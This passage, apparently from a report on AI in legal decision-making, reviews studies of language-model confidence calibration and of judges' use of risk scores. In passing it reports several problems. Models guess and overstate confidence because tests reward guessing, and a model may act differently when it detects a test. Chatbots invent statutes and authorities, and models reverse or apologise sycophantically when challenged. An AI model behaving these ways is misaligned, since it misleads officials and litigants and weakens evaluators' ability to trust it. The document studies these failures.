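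A right to challenge a program's output does little for a person who cannot pay for an expert. A strict rule like Rule 707 can also hurt the people it is meant to protect, because it would apply to both sides. If a program's analysis supported a poor defendant's alibi, he would ordinarily have to find an expert before the jury could hear about the analysis. Courts could reduce the imbalance by appointing independent experts, or by relying on one public validation study for all cases that use the same version of a program.

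Companies also resist disclosure to protect trade secrets. New York City's laboratory used its own DNA program, and after a judge ordered it to release the code in 2016, a defence expert found a function that dropped some data from the calculation without telling users. In 2015 Queensland authorities disclosed that a coding error in STRmix, another DNA program, had affected 60 cases. In *State v. Pickett* (2021), a New Jersey appeals court ordered that defence experts be allowed to examine the code of TrueAllele, a commercial DNA program, under a confidentiality order, which seems a sensible compromise. Without the code, outsiders may miss a fault that appears only in rare conditions, but they can still measure error rates if they can run the program. The notes to the May 2026 redraft therefore include the question of whether independent evaluators can get research licences.

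Validation studies also go out of date, because a new version of a program may make different mistakes. Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou tested OpenAI's GPT-4 in March and June 2023 on telling prime numbers from other numbers, and its accuracy fell from 84 to 51 per cent under the same product name. An agency could keep the validated version, but it would also keep that version's faults, and the developer may stop supporting it. Otherwise the agency has to repeat the tests after every update, on cases the developer has not seen, because a program trained on the test cases will do better on them than on new claimants.

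## Do AI systems know when they are right?

An official may rely on a machine's confidence if outside tests show that it tracks how often the machine is right. Such tests are easy to run on language models when the questions have known answers, and researchers published many in 2026. In most of them, a model's confidence was higher for its right answers than for its wrong ones. But the confidence percentages were often too high, especially on hard questions, and results could differ greatly between models from the same company.

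### How researchers test confidence

A tester collects questions with known answers and asks the model for an answer and the probability that it is correct. ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *ConfidenceBench*, told models to write 100 if they were completely certain and 25 if they were guessing among four options. The tester then sorts the answers into groups by stated probability and compares the average probability in each group with the share of correct answers. The expected calibration error is the average gap, with larger groups counting for more:

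expected calibration error = sum over groups of (group's share of all answers) × |average stated probability − share correct|

Suppose a model answers 100 questions. It reports 95 per cent confidence in 60 answers, of which 48 are right (80 per cent), and 60 per cent confidence in the other 40, of which 26 are right (65 per cent). The gaps are 15 and 5 points, so the calibration error, weighted by group size, is 0.6 × 15 + 0.4 × 5 = 11 points. The model's average confidence is 81 per cent and its accuracy is 74 per cent. Comparing only these averages would show a gap of 7 points, because the model's underconfidence in the second group partly hides its overconfidence in the first. The calibration error also depends somewhat on where the tester draws the boundaries between groups.

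Calibration error ignores resolution, so researchers usually add the Brier score, which takes both into account. Lower Brier scores are better. The score is also "proper", meaning that a source gets the best expected result by reporting the probability it really has. If an answer has a 70 per cent chance of being right, stating 70 per cent gives an expected score of 0.21, compared with 0.25 for stating 50 per cent and 0.30 for stating 100 per cent.

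A third measure concerns only ranking. It is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, so a score of 50 per cent is no better than tossing a coin. *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition* (2026), which covers 20 models and includes a set of legal tasks, uses the word "calibration" for this kind of ranking. An agency told that a product is well calibrated should ask which property the tester measured.

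### Why signals from the same model differ

The probability that a model computes for the next piece of text depends on everything it has already written. In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) point out that once a model's reasoning has stated that the answer should be C, the letter C becomes very probable, however weak the reasoning was. In the three models where they could make the comparison, these probabilities tended to be higher than the confidence the models stated, and the stated confidence was often slightly better calibrated. The probability can also be split between different wordings of the same conclusion, such as "liable" and "at fault".

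Stated confidence follows habits of human writing. Michael and colleagues found that when ordinary chat models stated a probability, they gave a multiple of five 91 per cent of the time, while fewer than 1 per cent of the underlying text probabilities were multiples of five. A stated "90 per cent" may therefore be more a conventional phrase than a measurement.

Agreement among a model's repeated answers helps show whether it is right only if its mistakes vary from one attempt to the next. *Calibrating LLM Judges* (Radharapu, Saxena and colleagues, 2025) compared this agreement with stated confidence in models that choose the better of two answers. When a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers set during training) predicted which answer people would prefer, agreement among ten attempts had a calibration error of 8 points and stated confidence had one of 19. For a Llama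 model with 70 billion parameters, the error was 23 points for agreement and 12 for stated confidence, so neither signal is reliably better.

A model can also contain information about its mistakes that its stated confidence does not reflect. Cacioli (2026), in *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence*, tested Google's small Gemma 3 model on 1,000 trivia questions. It was right on 57 per cent of them but stated nearly maximum confidence on 98 per cent. Its stated confidence ranked a right answer above a wrong one only 55 per cent of the time. A measure of how spread out its text probabilities were did so 70 per cent of the time, and a probe, a small program that reads the model's internal activity, did so 80 per cent of the time. These results come from one researcher's study of one small model, and larger models usually do better at stating their confidence.

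### Overconfident on hard questions

Michael and colleagues gave six sets of questions to 11 models, including OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. The sets covered trivia, science, reading passages, logic puzzles from the American law school admission test, spotting invented answers, and life expectancy. On average, the models assigned 88 per cent confidence to their preferred answers and were right 79 per cent of the time.

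This average combines overconfidence on hard tasks with underconfidence on easy ones, a pattern that psychologists have long observed in people and call the hard-easy effect. The models were overconfident on the logic puzzles, where they were right only 59 per cent of the time, and on spotting invented answers. Nearly all of them were underconfident on the science questions and the reading passages, which were easier for them. Their confidence varied with difficulty, but less than their accuracy did.

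The life expectancy questions show the effect most clearly, because Michael and colleagues could change the difficulty without changing the subject. The model is given a person's sex and current age, guesses the age at death, and states the probability that the guess is right to within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years. American life tables give the true probability. When the guess had to be within one year, the models stated a probability of 34 per cent on average, while the true figure was 10 per cent. When it had to be within 20 years, they stated 81 per cent on average, and the true figure was 92 per cent.

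Officials can settle easy cases themselves. They need a warning about the hard ones, but those are the cases on which the models were most overconfident.

Five of the models were reasoning models, which developers train to write out long working before they answer. On the life expectancy questions, their average confidence was 53.5 per cent, against a true average probability of 54.2 per cent. The six ordinary chat models had an average confidence of 66.5 per cent, against a true average of 52.8 per cent. The correlation between stated confidence and the true probability was 0.94 for the reasoning models and 0.48 for the others. The reasoning models did considerably better, though the life tables may have been in the models' training data.

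Michael and colleagues discarded answers they could not process and kept only questions that every model had answered, which left 86 of the 230 logic puzzles. They also dropped 54 answers in which a model had hedged with phrases like "I'm not sure". If models made formatting errors most often on hard questions, including the discarded cases would probably have made the overconfidence look worse, while including the hedged answers would have made the models look a little more candid.

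### Fifteen newer models and one volunteer

ffrench-Constant and colleagues tested 15 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, some of them from early 2026, on 200 multiple-choice questions that they have kept private so that developers cannot train on them. Some needed careful arithmetic or a mental picture of moving objects. Others asked for a particular word in a famous book, such as the fifth word of a chapter of *Harry Potter*. Fifty were practically unknowable, such as the colour of a certain kiosk in Madrid on a certain day. Each model answered everything three times. One human volunteer also answered all 200, with internet access and one minute per question.

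Someone who guesses among four options and states 25 per cent confidence has an expected Brier score of 0.25 × 0.75² + 0.75 × 0.25² = 0.1875. Five of the 15 models did worse than this, though the comparison is a little unfair to a model that is right far more often than a guesser. A better comparison is with the score the same model would have got by stating its overall accuracy as its confidence in every answer. That score is the model's accuracy multiplied by one minus its accuracy, and the last column shows it for five models and the volunteer.

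| | Accuracy | Brier score | Score with the same confidence for every answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0 per cent | 0.103 | 0.182 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 82.7 per cent | 0.103 | 0.143 |
| Human volunteer | 70.5 per cent | 0.105 | 0.208 |
| GPT-5 Standard | 76.6 per cent | 0.117 | 0.179 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 67.3 per cent | 0.191 | 0.220 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 55.3 per cent | 0.367 | 0.247 |

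Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview have the same score, although Gemini was right more often, because Claude's confidence better separated its right answers from its wrong ones. The volunteer was right least often of the three but had the most informative confidence. Claude Opus 4.1 is one of the five models that did worse than an honest guesser, but its confidence carried some information. Users of Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, a smaller model, would have done much better to ignore its stated confidence and assume that every answer had a 55 per cent chance of being right.

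These results are favourable to the best models. Two of them matched a person who could look things up, and Anthropic's Opus models improved from 0.191 to 0.149 to 0.103 over three versions. On the unknowable questions, the stronger models recognisably signalled that they were guessing, and if anything their confidence was too low. But the comparison with people is weak because it relies on a single volunteer, and nobody outside the project can check the questions. A newer product can also be much worse than an older one. Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite did worse than both models from the previous generation, so an agency cannot infer the quality of a model's confidence from its release date or its maker.

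Real legal questions resemble the questions about a word in a book. They rarely look unknowable, every option is plausible, and a model can easily mistake a wrong one for something it remembers. A model may also behave differently when it detects that it is being tested, so a good benchmark result leaves some doubt about whether its confidence is reliable in ordinary use.

### Wrong about the law at nine out of ten

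The most direct test on legal conclusions comes from India. For *Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?* (2026), John, Singh and Panachakel wrote 60 short contract law disputes based on decided cases, with names and dates removed. In early 2026 they gave the disputes to ChatGPT running GPT-5.2, the search service Perplexity, and Meta AI inside WhatsApp, all through their public interfaces. Each service had to give a verdict, the statute supporting it, and its confidence from 1 to 10.

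| | Right | Wrong | Wrong at 9 or 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 53 | 7 | 4 |
| Perplexity | 46 | 14 | 9 |
| Meta AI | 41 | 19 | 19 |

John and colleagues report the last column as a share of all 60 cases, which they call the high-confidence error rate. The rates are 6.7, 15 and 31.7 per cent. A service can have a low rate because it is right more often, even if its confidence tracks its mistakes poorly. ChatGPT had the lowest rate and the highest average confidence, at 9.4.

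An official who sees a confidence score of 9 wants to know what share of the answers scored 9 or 10 were wrong. The reported rate is the minimum for that share, because each service gave at most 60 answers at that level. At least 32 per cent of Meta AI's answers at that level were therefore wrong. All 19 of its errors were scored 9 or 10, so none of its wrong answers had a lower score.

A busy lawyer could easily miss some of the errors. India changed its law in 2018 so that courts, which previously had discretion, would usually order a party to carry out a contract. The Supreme Court ruled in 2022 that the change did not apply to older contracts, but it recalled that judgment in 2024. Meta AI treated the question as settled, with a confidence of 10. In another case, Perplexity invented a seven-day period for fixing a breach, although the statute requires 30 days' written notice.

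John and colleagues suspect that the large number of judgments from before 2018 outweighs the newer statute in the models. They call this "precedent overfitting" and admit that they cannot establish it from outside the models. Their figures support it only weakly, because accuracy fell steadily through the six groups of ten cases, and each service got just one fewer case right in the 2018 group than in the group before it.

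The instructions probably raised the confidence as well. They told each service to act as the equivalent of a Supreme Court justice and give a definitive verdict, and John and colleagues acknowledge that this may have raised the scores. Still, officials and litigants may well write similar instructions. A confidence score from 1 to 10 is also not quite a probability. After its sixtieth answer, Meta AI made up 30 more disputes unprompted, with verdicts, invented authorities and high confidence.

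The researchers also surveyed 380 Indian law students. Four in five had come across a fake citation from an AI system, and 82 per cent knew that submitting one could put them in contempt of court. But 71 per cent had received no formal training in the ethical use of AI, and 53 per cent checked its output only sometimes. Students who had seen several fakes averaged 4.2 on a five-point scale of how often they verified citations, while those who had seen none averaged 2.8.

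John and colleagues suggest that students learn to check after they have been caught out. It is just as plausible that students notice fakes because they check, since a student who never checks will hardly ever notice one. The survey cannot distinguish between these explanations, and it used a convenience sample. If the second is right, many of the students who reported no fakes have missed them.

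### Forecasts of real events

The best evidence in favour of AI probabilities comes from public forecasting contests. The questions concern future events, so the answers cannot have been in any model's training data. On Metaculus, a forecasting website, entrants give a probability that, say, a ceasefire will hold until the end of the month, and they can revise it as news arrives. The site scores them by the logarithm of the probability they gave to what happened, relative to the other entrants. Someone who gave 90 per cent to an event that does not occur loses two and a half times as much as someone who gave 60, so entrants cannot do well by overstating their confidence.

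Each season Metaculus runs a Cup open to people and machines. In the summer of 2025 a system built by the British company Mantic came eighth, which surprised many forecasters. In 2026 an AI won one of the Cups.

This is stronger evidence than any benchmark of trivia or exam questions. It shows that a machine's probabilities can be better than those of hundreds of motivated people on questions that the organisers did not choose to suit machines. It also bears directly on official decisions that depend on the same type of forecast, such as whether a defendant will return to court. The New York bail simulation produced similar evidence with a much simpler program.

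The result carries over less well to verdicts about the past. Forecasters learn within weeks whether they were right and can use this to improve their systems, but most findings of guilt or fraud have no known answer to check against. A Cup also has only a few dozen questions, so luck affects who comes first. Because scores build up over the life of each question, a system that updates every forecast daily has an advantage over people who forecast in their spare time. Developers also usually set up the language models they enter to search the news, produce many forecasts and combine them into one, so a caseworker who simply asks a chatbot for a probability is using a much cruder system.

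### Why the numbers come out too high

Models guess partly because of how developers grade them. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Adam Kalai and colleagues argue that most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model asked for a stranger's birthday scores better on average by guessing, which gives it a 1 in 365 chance of a point. Developers who select and train models by such tests therefore reward guessing.

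OpenAI, where Kalai works, illustrated the problem by comparing two of its own models on a set of short factual questions. The o4-mini model got 24 per cent right and 75 per cent wrong, and declined to answer 1 per cent. A later model got 22 per cent right and 26 per cent wrong, and declined 52 per cent. A ranking by accuracy would put o4-mini first, although it made nearly three times as many mistakes.

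Kalai and colleagues propose that tests announce a penalty for wrong answers. If a right answer earns one point and a wrong one loses t ÷ (1 − t) points, answering is worthwhile only when the probability of being right is above t. For a threshold of 90 per cent, the penalty is nine points. The same calculation applies to the criminal standard of proof, with wrongful convictions in place of wrong answers. The argument explains well why models answer when they should abstain. It explains less directly why they report high confidence in their guesses, though a model that developers never reward for expressing doubt has little opportunity to learn when to express it.

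Post-training may add to the problem. After a model has learned to continue text, its developers train it further to give answers that people rate highly. Michael and colleagues suggest that if people prefer assured answers, this will teach the model to sound assured. OpenAI's 2023 findings on GPT-4 fit this idea, since the model's confidence on exam questions matched its accuracy closely before post-training and much less closely afterwards.

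Zhao, He and colleagues (2026), in *Wired for Overconfidence*, looked for the cause of overconfidence inside two small open models, one from the Qwen family and one from the Llama family. Each model answered a factual question and then rated its confidence from 0 to 99. When the answer was wrong, the researchers replaced it in the conversation with the correct one and had the model rate its confidence again. They focused on cases where the model was much less confident in the correct answer than in its own wrong one, and traced which internal components accounted for the difference.

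They found a small group of components, mainly in the middle and later stages of the calculation, that push the model's stated confidence upwards. These components were largely the same across three sets of questions. Removing the 3,000 most important connections, fewer than 0.6 per cent of the model's total, eliminated about three quarters of this effect. Further checks indicated that the components respond to whatever answer the model has chosen, largely regardless of whether it is correct. This would explain how a model can contain usable information about its mistakes, as the probes show, and still report a confidence of 95 in those answers.

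Damping ten of these components made the models' stated confidence better calibrated. On questions about obscure people and things, the calibration error fell from 49 points to 11 in the Qwen model and from 57 to 2 in the Llama model. On exam questions, it fell by only a third in Qwen and just over half in Llama. Some of the gain may come from lowering confidence in every answer alike. The setting that gave the Llama model its smallest calibration error, 1.8 points, had a worse Brier score than a milder setting with an error of 6.3 points. Zhao and colleagues think that post-training may have strengthened the components, but they did not compare the models before and after it. Most of the evidence comes from models far smaller than those behind commercial chatbots.

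Giving a model more text can also raise its confidence. Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues (2026), in *Quality Without Usefulness*, asked GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 to judge how accurate a forecast of a household's electricity use would be. With the basic data, the models were right 36 per cent of the time and rated their confidence 3.3 out of 5. With extra statistics and a written explanation, they were right 39 per cent of the time, a difference that could be due to chance, but their confidence rose to 3.9. A separate control showed that explanations raised confidence even when they contained nothing useful. If the same happens with case files, a model will be more confident in its verdict on a thick file than on a thin one, even if the extra pages contain no useful evidence.

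### Correcting the numbers on known cases

The simplest remedy is to correct the model's output without changing the model. Temperature scaling, the most common method, raises the odds to a power that an engineer chooses by testing the correction on cases with known answers. If the power is one half, odds of 99 to 1 become about 10 to 1, so a confidence of 99 per cent falls to 91 and one of 80 per cent falls to 67. Platt scaling also multiplies all the odds by a constant, so it can move every probability up or down. Neither method normally changes the order of the cases, so neither can add resolution.

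An agency would like to make this correction once and use it everywhere. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify*, tested whether that works. They had 13 models read questions and other models' answers, and state the probability that each answer was correct. The questions came from eight fields, including mathematics, programming and summarising. Afrin and Shihab fitted a correction in one field and applied it in another, for 1,176 combinations in all.

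In the main group of 448 combinations, a Platt correction from another field worsened the Brier score 34 per cent of the time, while temperature scaling fitted on 16 known cases from the new field worsened it 9 per cent of the time. Afrin and Shihab highlight this contrast, but it compares two methods as well as two sources of data. Temperature scaling borrowed from another field worsened the score 13 per cent of the time, and Platt scaling fitted on the 16 new cases did so 12 per cent of the time. Borrowing is therefore much riskier with Platt scaling, the more flexible method, presumably because its correction reflects how hard the old field was and is wrong when the new one is harder or easier.

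A correction borrowed from another field could do more harm to stronger models, because their original confidence scores were better. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the only leading commercial model tested, borrowed Platt scaling worsened the average Brier score from 0.232 to about 0.284. Platt scaling fitted on 16 cases from the new field improved the average to about 0.180 and never worsened the score. Each field had only 40 questions, so the individual results are noisy, and one commercial model cannot represent the rest.

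Afrin and Shihab prove that an agency cannot tell whether a correction to a model's confidence still applies just by checking that the model is as accurate on the new work as on the old. Suppose a model gives half its answers a confidence of 25 per cent and the other half 75 per cent, and both figures are exactly right on the old task. On a new task, the answers given 25 per cent might be right 75 per cent of the time, and those given 75 per cent might be right 25 per cent of the time. The model is right half the time on both tasks, but every confidence figure on the new task is wrong by 50 points. Afrin and Shihab also prove that no method can guarantee a good correction from new cases whose answers nobody knows, unless it assumes something about how the new cases resemble the old.

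If a fraud program's confidence percentages were corrected using housing claims, an agency therefore needs fresh cases before using them on disability claims. Sixteen cases were enough to help in this experiment, but a computer could mark most of the answers automatically. An agency would have to investigate each claim thoroughly to learn whether it was fraudulent, and if fraud is rare, 16 claims may not include any.

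Better probabilities did not always produce better decisions either. Afrin and Shihab tested a rule that accepted an answer when the model's confidence was at least 50 per cent. Platt scaling, fitted on data from the other fields, lowered many scores below this threshold. The share of accepted answers fell from 74 to 37 per cent, and the expected loss rose by more than 40 per cent.

### Reading confidence from the inside

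Radharapu and colleagues, who work at Meta, bypassed the model's words altogether. They trained probes to predict from a model's internal activity whether its choice between two answers was correct. The training data came from a collection of about 23,000 comparisons. The calibration errors for the Llama model with 70 billion parameters, in percentage points, are typical:

| Test | Stated confidence | Agreement among ten answers | Probe |
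|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness, same collection as the training data | 13.1 | 20.8 | 2.5 |
| Unfamiliar, difficult benchmark | 14.5 | 24.3 | 7.7 |
| Unfamiliar, easier benchmark | 4.5 | 5.2 | 6.7 |

The probe was far better on familiar material and kept most of its lead on a hard benchmark that was new to it. On the easier benchmark it was worse than simply asking the model. Radharapu and colleagues explain that the models were right so often there that their usual overconfidence happened to match their accuracy, while the probe remained cautious. They consider this caution desirable in legal or medical work, where a confident mistake is harmful. That is reasonable if a person then examines the doubtful cases, but caution also gives that person more cases to examine.

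Probes take little computation because they need only one answer from the model, while measuring agreement takes ten or more. But probes require access to the model's internal activity, which companies that sell models over the internet seldom give customers. A court that wanted a probe would have to use an open model or rely on the vendor to build the probe.

Cacioli tried to teach a model to put this internal information into words. Gemma 3 answered 2,000 questions ten times each, and Cacioli trained it to state the share of its attempts at each question that were correct. The first version, which he registered in advance, used only questions whose most common answer was right. Nearly all the training examples therefore showed high confidence, and the model's ability to rank its answers fell from 55 to 51 per cent. When he added the questions it usually got wrong, the figure rose to 77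 per cent on new questions.

The improved model almost always stated its confidence as either 5 or 95 per cent, and the answers it rated at 95 per cent were right 77 per cent of the time. Its accuracy on the trivia questions also fell, from 57 to 50 per cent. The training taught it to sort its answers into low-confidence and high-confidence groups, which is useful, but a reader who took the 95 per cent literally would still overestimate how often those answers were right.

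### When the user disagrees

An official who doubts an answer may tell the model that it is wrong and see whether it changes its position. *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* measured how 14 models respond to such challenges. The researchers asked the models questions that called for facts, explanations or advice in seven fields, including law. They then challenged each answer without offering new evidence, in terms that ranged from "I don't think that's quite right" to "That's completely false", and had another model classify the 32,340 replies.

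The models kept their original claim in 65 per cent of replies, softened it in 18 per cent, dropped it in 15 per cent and replaced it with a different one in 1.5 per cent. They agreed with, praised or apologised to the user in 85 per cent of replies, and most explicit apologies came with an unchanged claim, so their manner was a poor guide to what they had done with the claim. GPT-5.2 dropped its claim in 0.8 per cent of replies and a small DeepSeek model in 40 per cent. When the question asked for legal advice, 49 per cent of replies referred the user to a lawyer or another outside source, compared with 6 per cent for questions of fact in general.

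The classifying model agreed only moderately with human labels on which of the four things had happened to a claim, mainly because degrees of revision are hard to tell apart. Agreement was better on whether the claim had survived at all. More importantly, the researchers did not score whether the original answers were correct, so the results cannot show whether a model was right to hold firm. The paper also cites an earlier experiment in which models reversed about 46 per cent of their answers when a user asked whether they were sure, and their accuracy fell as a result.

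When a model changes its answer after being challenged, that is evidence of a mistake only if the model gives up wrong answers more readily than right ones, and even then the evidence may be weak. Suppose a model is right in 80 of 100 cases, and when challenged it drops 15 per cent of its right answers and 45 per cent of its wrong ones. It will abandon 12 right answers and 9 wrong ones, so an official who assumes that every abandoned answer was wrong will be mistaken more often than not. When the model keeps its answer, that answer is right 86 per cent of the time, only slightly more than the 80 per cent before the challenge.

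## What judges and officials do with a machine's verdict

The weighing view and the EU AI Act's oversight duty both depend on officials being able to accept a machine's verdict when it is right and override it when it is wrong. Officials may fail at this because of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it or to overlook what it fails to flag. Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick found both forms in a 1999 experiment with students at a flight simulator. Students whose computer normally alerted them to events missed 41 per cent of the events when it failed to do so, while students who had only the instruments missed 3 per cent. When the computer wrongly prompted students to act, about two thirds did so, although the other instruments contradicted it.

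Officials can also fail by overriding a machine that is right, and judges with risk scores seem to do this often. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026) review the research on these scores in *Man and Machine* and conclude that the scores have so far had modest effects at most on bail and sentencing. They find that judges override the scores at high rates, and that there is little evidence on when this helps. The scores also have limited predictive power. One review they cite found that pretrial tools rank a person who will offend or miss court above one who will not 64 to 73 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent by chance.

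### Judges who treat youth as a reason for mercy

Virginia's courts began using risk scores for some felony sentences in the early 2000s. If someone convicted of a nonviolent felony scored below a cut-off, the guidelines recommended an alternative to prison or jail. Stevenson and Doleac's *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (2019) compared offenders just below the cut-off with otherwise similar offenders just above it. The recommendation made imprisonment 6 percentage points less likely and sentences about 23 per cent shorter. Judges still followed fewer than half of these recommendations.

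Stevenson and Doleac estimated the overall effect by comparing offenders who were eligible for the score with those who were not, before and after the change. Prison time shifted from people with low scores to people with high ones, and the total stayed the same. If the score had helped judges identify dangerous offenders, reoffending should have fallen, but they found no robust evidence that it did. Judges also seemed to use the score less over time.

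The main explanation is probably age. Young people reoffend more, so the tool gave them high scores, but judges have long treated youth as a reason for a lighter sentence. The score raised young defendants' chance of imprisonment relative to older defendants by 4 percentage points, compared with 15 points in a simulation in which judges followed every recommendation. Stevenson and Doleac (2024), in the published version of the study, add that following every recommendation would have reduced imprisonment overall but lengthened young people's sentences.

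Many of these overrides were not prediction errors. A judge can agree that a nineteen-year-old is likely to reoffend and still think he deserves less punishment than a forty-year-old. Stevenson and Doleac suspect that earlier research, including the New York bail simulation, overestimated how often judges mispredict. But racial disparities grew in the courts that responded most to the score, partly because judges used their discretion to be more lenient towards white defendants with high scores than towards black defendants with the same scores.

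### What a recommendation adds to a score

A machine's output can change an official's decision without giving them new information about the case. In Kentucky, judges set bail by telephone after a court officer described the case, and the officer could mention whether the defendant's risk was low, moderate or high. From June 2011, a new law recommended release without money bail for everyone at low or moderate risk, though risk was still calculated the same way. In *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, Albright (2025) used about 131,000 cases from before and after the change to isolate the effect of the recommendation.

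For cases near the boundary between moderate and high risk, the recommendation raised the share of defendants released without money bail by 30 to 40 per cent. Judges could already hear the risk level, so the recommendation should have made no difference if they cared only about the information. The same law also required judges to consider the risk level, which accounted for part of the raw increase. Albright estimated that judges were already using it in about 80 per cent of cases, and reduced her figure to allow for the rest.

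Her explanation is that the recommendation protects judges from blame. If a judge releases someone who then commits a crime, the judge can point out that the state recommended release. Stevenson and Doleac suggest something similar about the sentencing of sex offenders in Virginia. The score there could only authorise longer sentences, but average sentences fell, perhaps because a low score gave judges political cover. Neither study observed judges' motives directly. But if the explanation is right, an official's deference to a verdict may be weak evidence that he finds it credible.

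Whoever sets the cut-off therefore has considerable influence. Kentucky recommended release for risk groups that included about 90 per cent of defendants, although judges had been releasing only 32 per cent without money bail. The state could have used the same risk scores to make a much stricter recommendation. The influence may not last, since an earlier study by Stevenson of the same law found that judges gradually returned to their old habits.

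### Which overrides beat the algorithm

The most detailed evidence on overrides comes from *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023), which covers 37,855 bail cases that 62 judges decided in a large mid-Atlantic US city between 2016 and 2020. The judges overrode 12 per cent of the algorithm's recommendations to release and 54 per cent of its recommendations to detain.

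These decisions are hard to compare by their results, since a judge may override the algorithm simply to release more people. Angelova and colleagues therefore asked what would have happened if the algorithm had released the same number of people as each judge, starting with those it ranked safest. If the judge's choices led to fewer missed court dates and new arrests than the algorithm's would have, her overrides had improved on it. As in the New York bail simulation, the researchers used the near-random assignment of cases to judges to estimate how detained people would have behaved had they been released.

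Nine in ten judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it. Nearly 70 per cent would have done better by choosing at random which recommendations to override. Overall, discretion raised the misconduct rate by 2.4 percentage points, from about 16 per cent. The other tenth beat the algorithm, so a person and a machine together can do better than the machine alone.

The successful judges overrode the algorithm about as often as the others, and for defendants who looked similar on paper. The two groups differed in how they used facts the algorithm did not have. In a survey, the successful judges gave more weight to mental health, drug use and whether the defendant could afford bail, while the less successful judges gave more to race and other demographic factors. The less successful judges also detained more low-risk people after a case in which another defendant had been arrested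 for a violent crime while on release. Experience made little difference, but the successful judges were much less likely to have worked in law enforcement.

This supports the exception for facts the machine lacks, which preemptionists and defenders of weighing both accept, but it also shows how rarely judges use the exception well. The judges usually decided from a written report before the hearing. They might do better if they listened to the defendant first, although the old research on clinicians' interviews gives little reason to expect it. Unlike sentencing, bail in this city had only one lawful purpose, preventing misconduct before trial, so the judges could not justify their overrides as mercy.

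A court could try to identify its best judges and let only them override. But with 62 judges, each had only about 500 released defendants on average. If 16 per cent of those defendants commit misconduct, chance alone can easily move a judge's rate by 3 percentage points in either direction, which is more than the average effect of overriding. Angelova and colleagues say that their figures for individual judges are generally too imprecise to identify which judges override well.

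### Two randomised trials

The strongest test of whether a score helps judges is to show it to them in randomly chosen cases and hide it in the rest. Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues analysed such a trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2024). The trial used the Public Safety Assessment, a tool that rates a defendant's risk from age and criminal history and recommends release or cash bail. Among 1,891 first arrests, judges who saw the recommendation agreed with it about 6 percentage points more often. But they were no better at requiring cash bail from people who would have offended or missed court if released without it, and releasing the rest.

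Following the tool's recommendations alone would have led to worse decisions than the judges made, mainly because more people who would have caused no trouble would have been given cash bail. A language model tested on the same cases also did worse than the judges. These results are interim, and the researchers present them as an illustration of their method.

These results seem to contradict those of Angelova and colleagues because the two studies measure different things. Angelova and colleagues set the algorithm's release rate equal to the judge's, so they compare only how well each ranks defendants. Ben-Michael and colleagues take the tool's recommendations as issued. In cases where judges did not see the recommendations, the tool recommended cash bail for 36 per cent of defendants, while the judges required it from 25 per cent. A tool can rank people better than a judge and still give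 worse advice if someone has set its cut-off badly.

*Triage Score* (Imai, Shin and colleagues, 2026) reports a related trial of 9,855 cases in four Utah counties, in which judges decided from the police officer's statement and other papers without a hearing. The judges were much harsher than the tool. Where the tool recommended release without cash bail, they required cash from 80 per cent of defendants when they did not see the recommendation and from 72 per cent when they did. The tool influenced the judges, but they still rejected most of its recommendations to release.

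Imai and colleagues also question what such a tool should predict. A risk score estimates what a person will do if released without conditions, not whether bail would make a difference. Some people would behave the same way with or without bail. Bail would prevent others from offending, and might push a few into it, for instance if they lost their jobs in jail. A judge who releases a high-risk defendant is right if bail would not have helped. In the group without the score, 17 per cent of those whom judges released against the tool's advice were arrested or cited again within two years, compared with 10 per cent of those whom judge and tool agreed to release. The tool had therefore identified riskier people, but these figures do not show how many of the offences bail would have prevented.

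### When a pair does better than its stronger member

In *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (2024), Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone combined the results of 106 experiments that measured how well people did alone, how well an AI system did alone, and how well they did together. On average, the pair did better than people alone but worse than whichever of the two was better alone. The shortfall was small by statisticians' standards, at 0.23 standard deviations, but unlikely to be due to chance.

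Adding the AI system usually improved the result when people were better at the task than the system, but adding people usually made the result worse when the system was better. In one experiment on spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55 per cent of the time, the system 73 per cent and the pair 69 per cent. In another, on identifying birds, people were right 81 per cent of the time, the system 73 per cent and the pair 90 per cent. A likely reason is that people who know a subject well also know better when to trust advice about it. Pairs also tended to lose accuracy when they had to choose between given options, as a judge does when deciding on bail, and did better at creating things such as text or images.

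This is a problem for oversight rules, because an agency has most reason to adopt a machine when it is more accurate than the officials, and the officials' corrections are least likely to help in those cases. But an agency that may not lawfully let a machine decide alone should compare officials who use the machine with officials who don't, and on average people did better with a machine than without one. The Wisconsin trial suggests that even this gain may not appear in court. Most of the experiments also used volunteers and short tasks, and the review covered work published before the middle of 2023, so it includes few language models.

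### Showing people the confidence

Vaccaro and colleagues found no significant difference between experiments that displayed the machine's confidence and experiments that did not. An experiment by Yunfeng Zhang, Vera Liao and Rachel Bellamy (2020) suggests why. Volunteers predicted whether people earned more than $50,000 a year, with advice from a program. When they saw the program's confidence, they followed its advice more when it was sure and less when it was not, but the combined accuracy of volunteer and program did not improve. The volunteers seem to have known little that the program did not, so they were usually unsure when it was. A low confidence score helps an official only if the official can then find out something more.

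Language models add another problem because their wording suggests confidence even when they give no number. Mark Steyvers and colleagues (2025), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, showed people answers from models including GPT-4o and asked how likely each was to be right. People overestimated the accuracy when they read the models' usual explanations. Longer explanations made them more confident, even when the answers were no more accurate. When the researchers changed the wording to match the model's internal confidence, people's estimates became more accurate and they got better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

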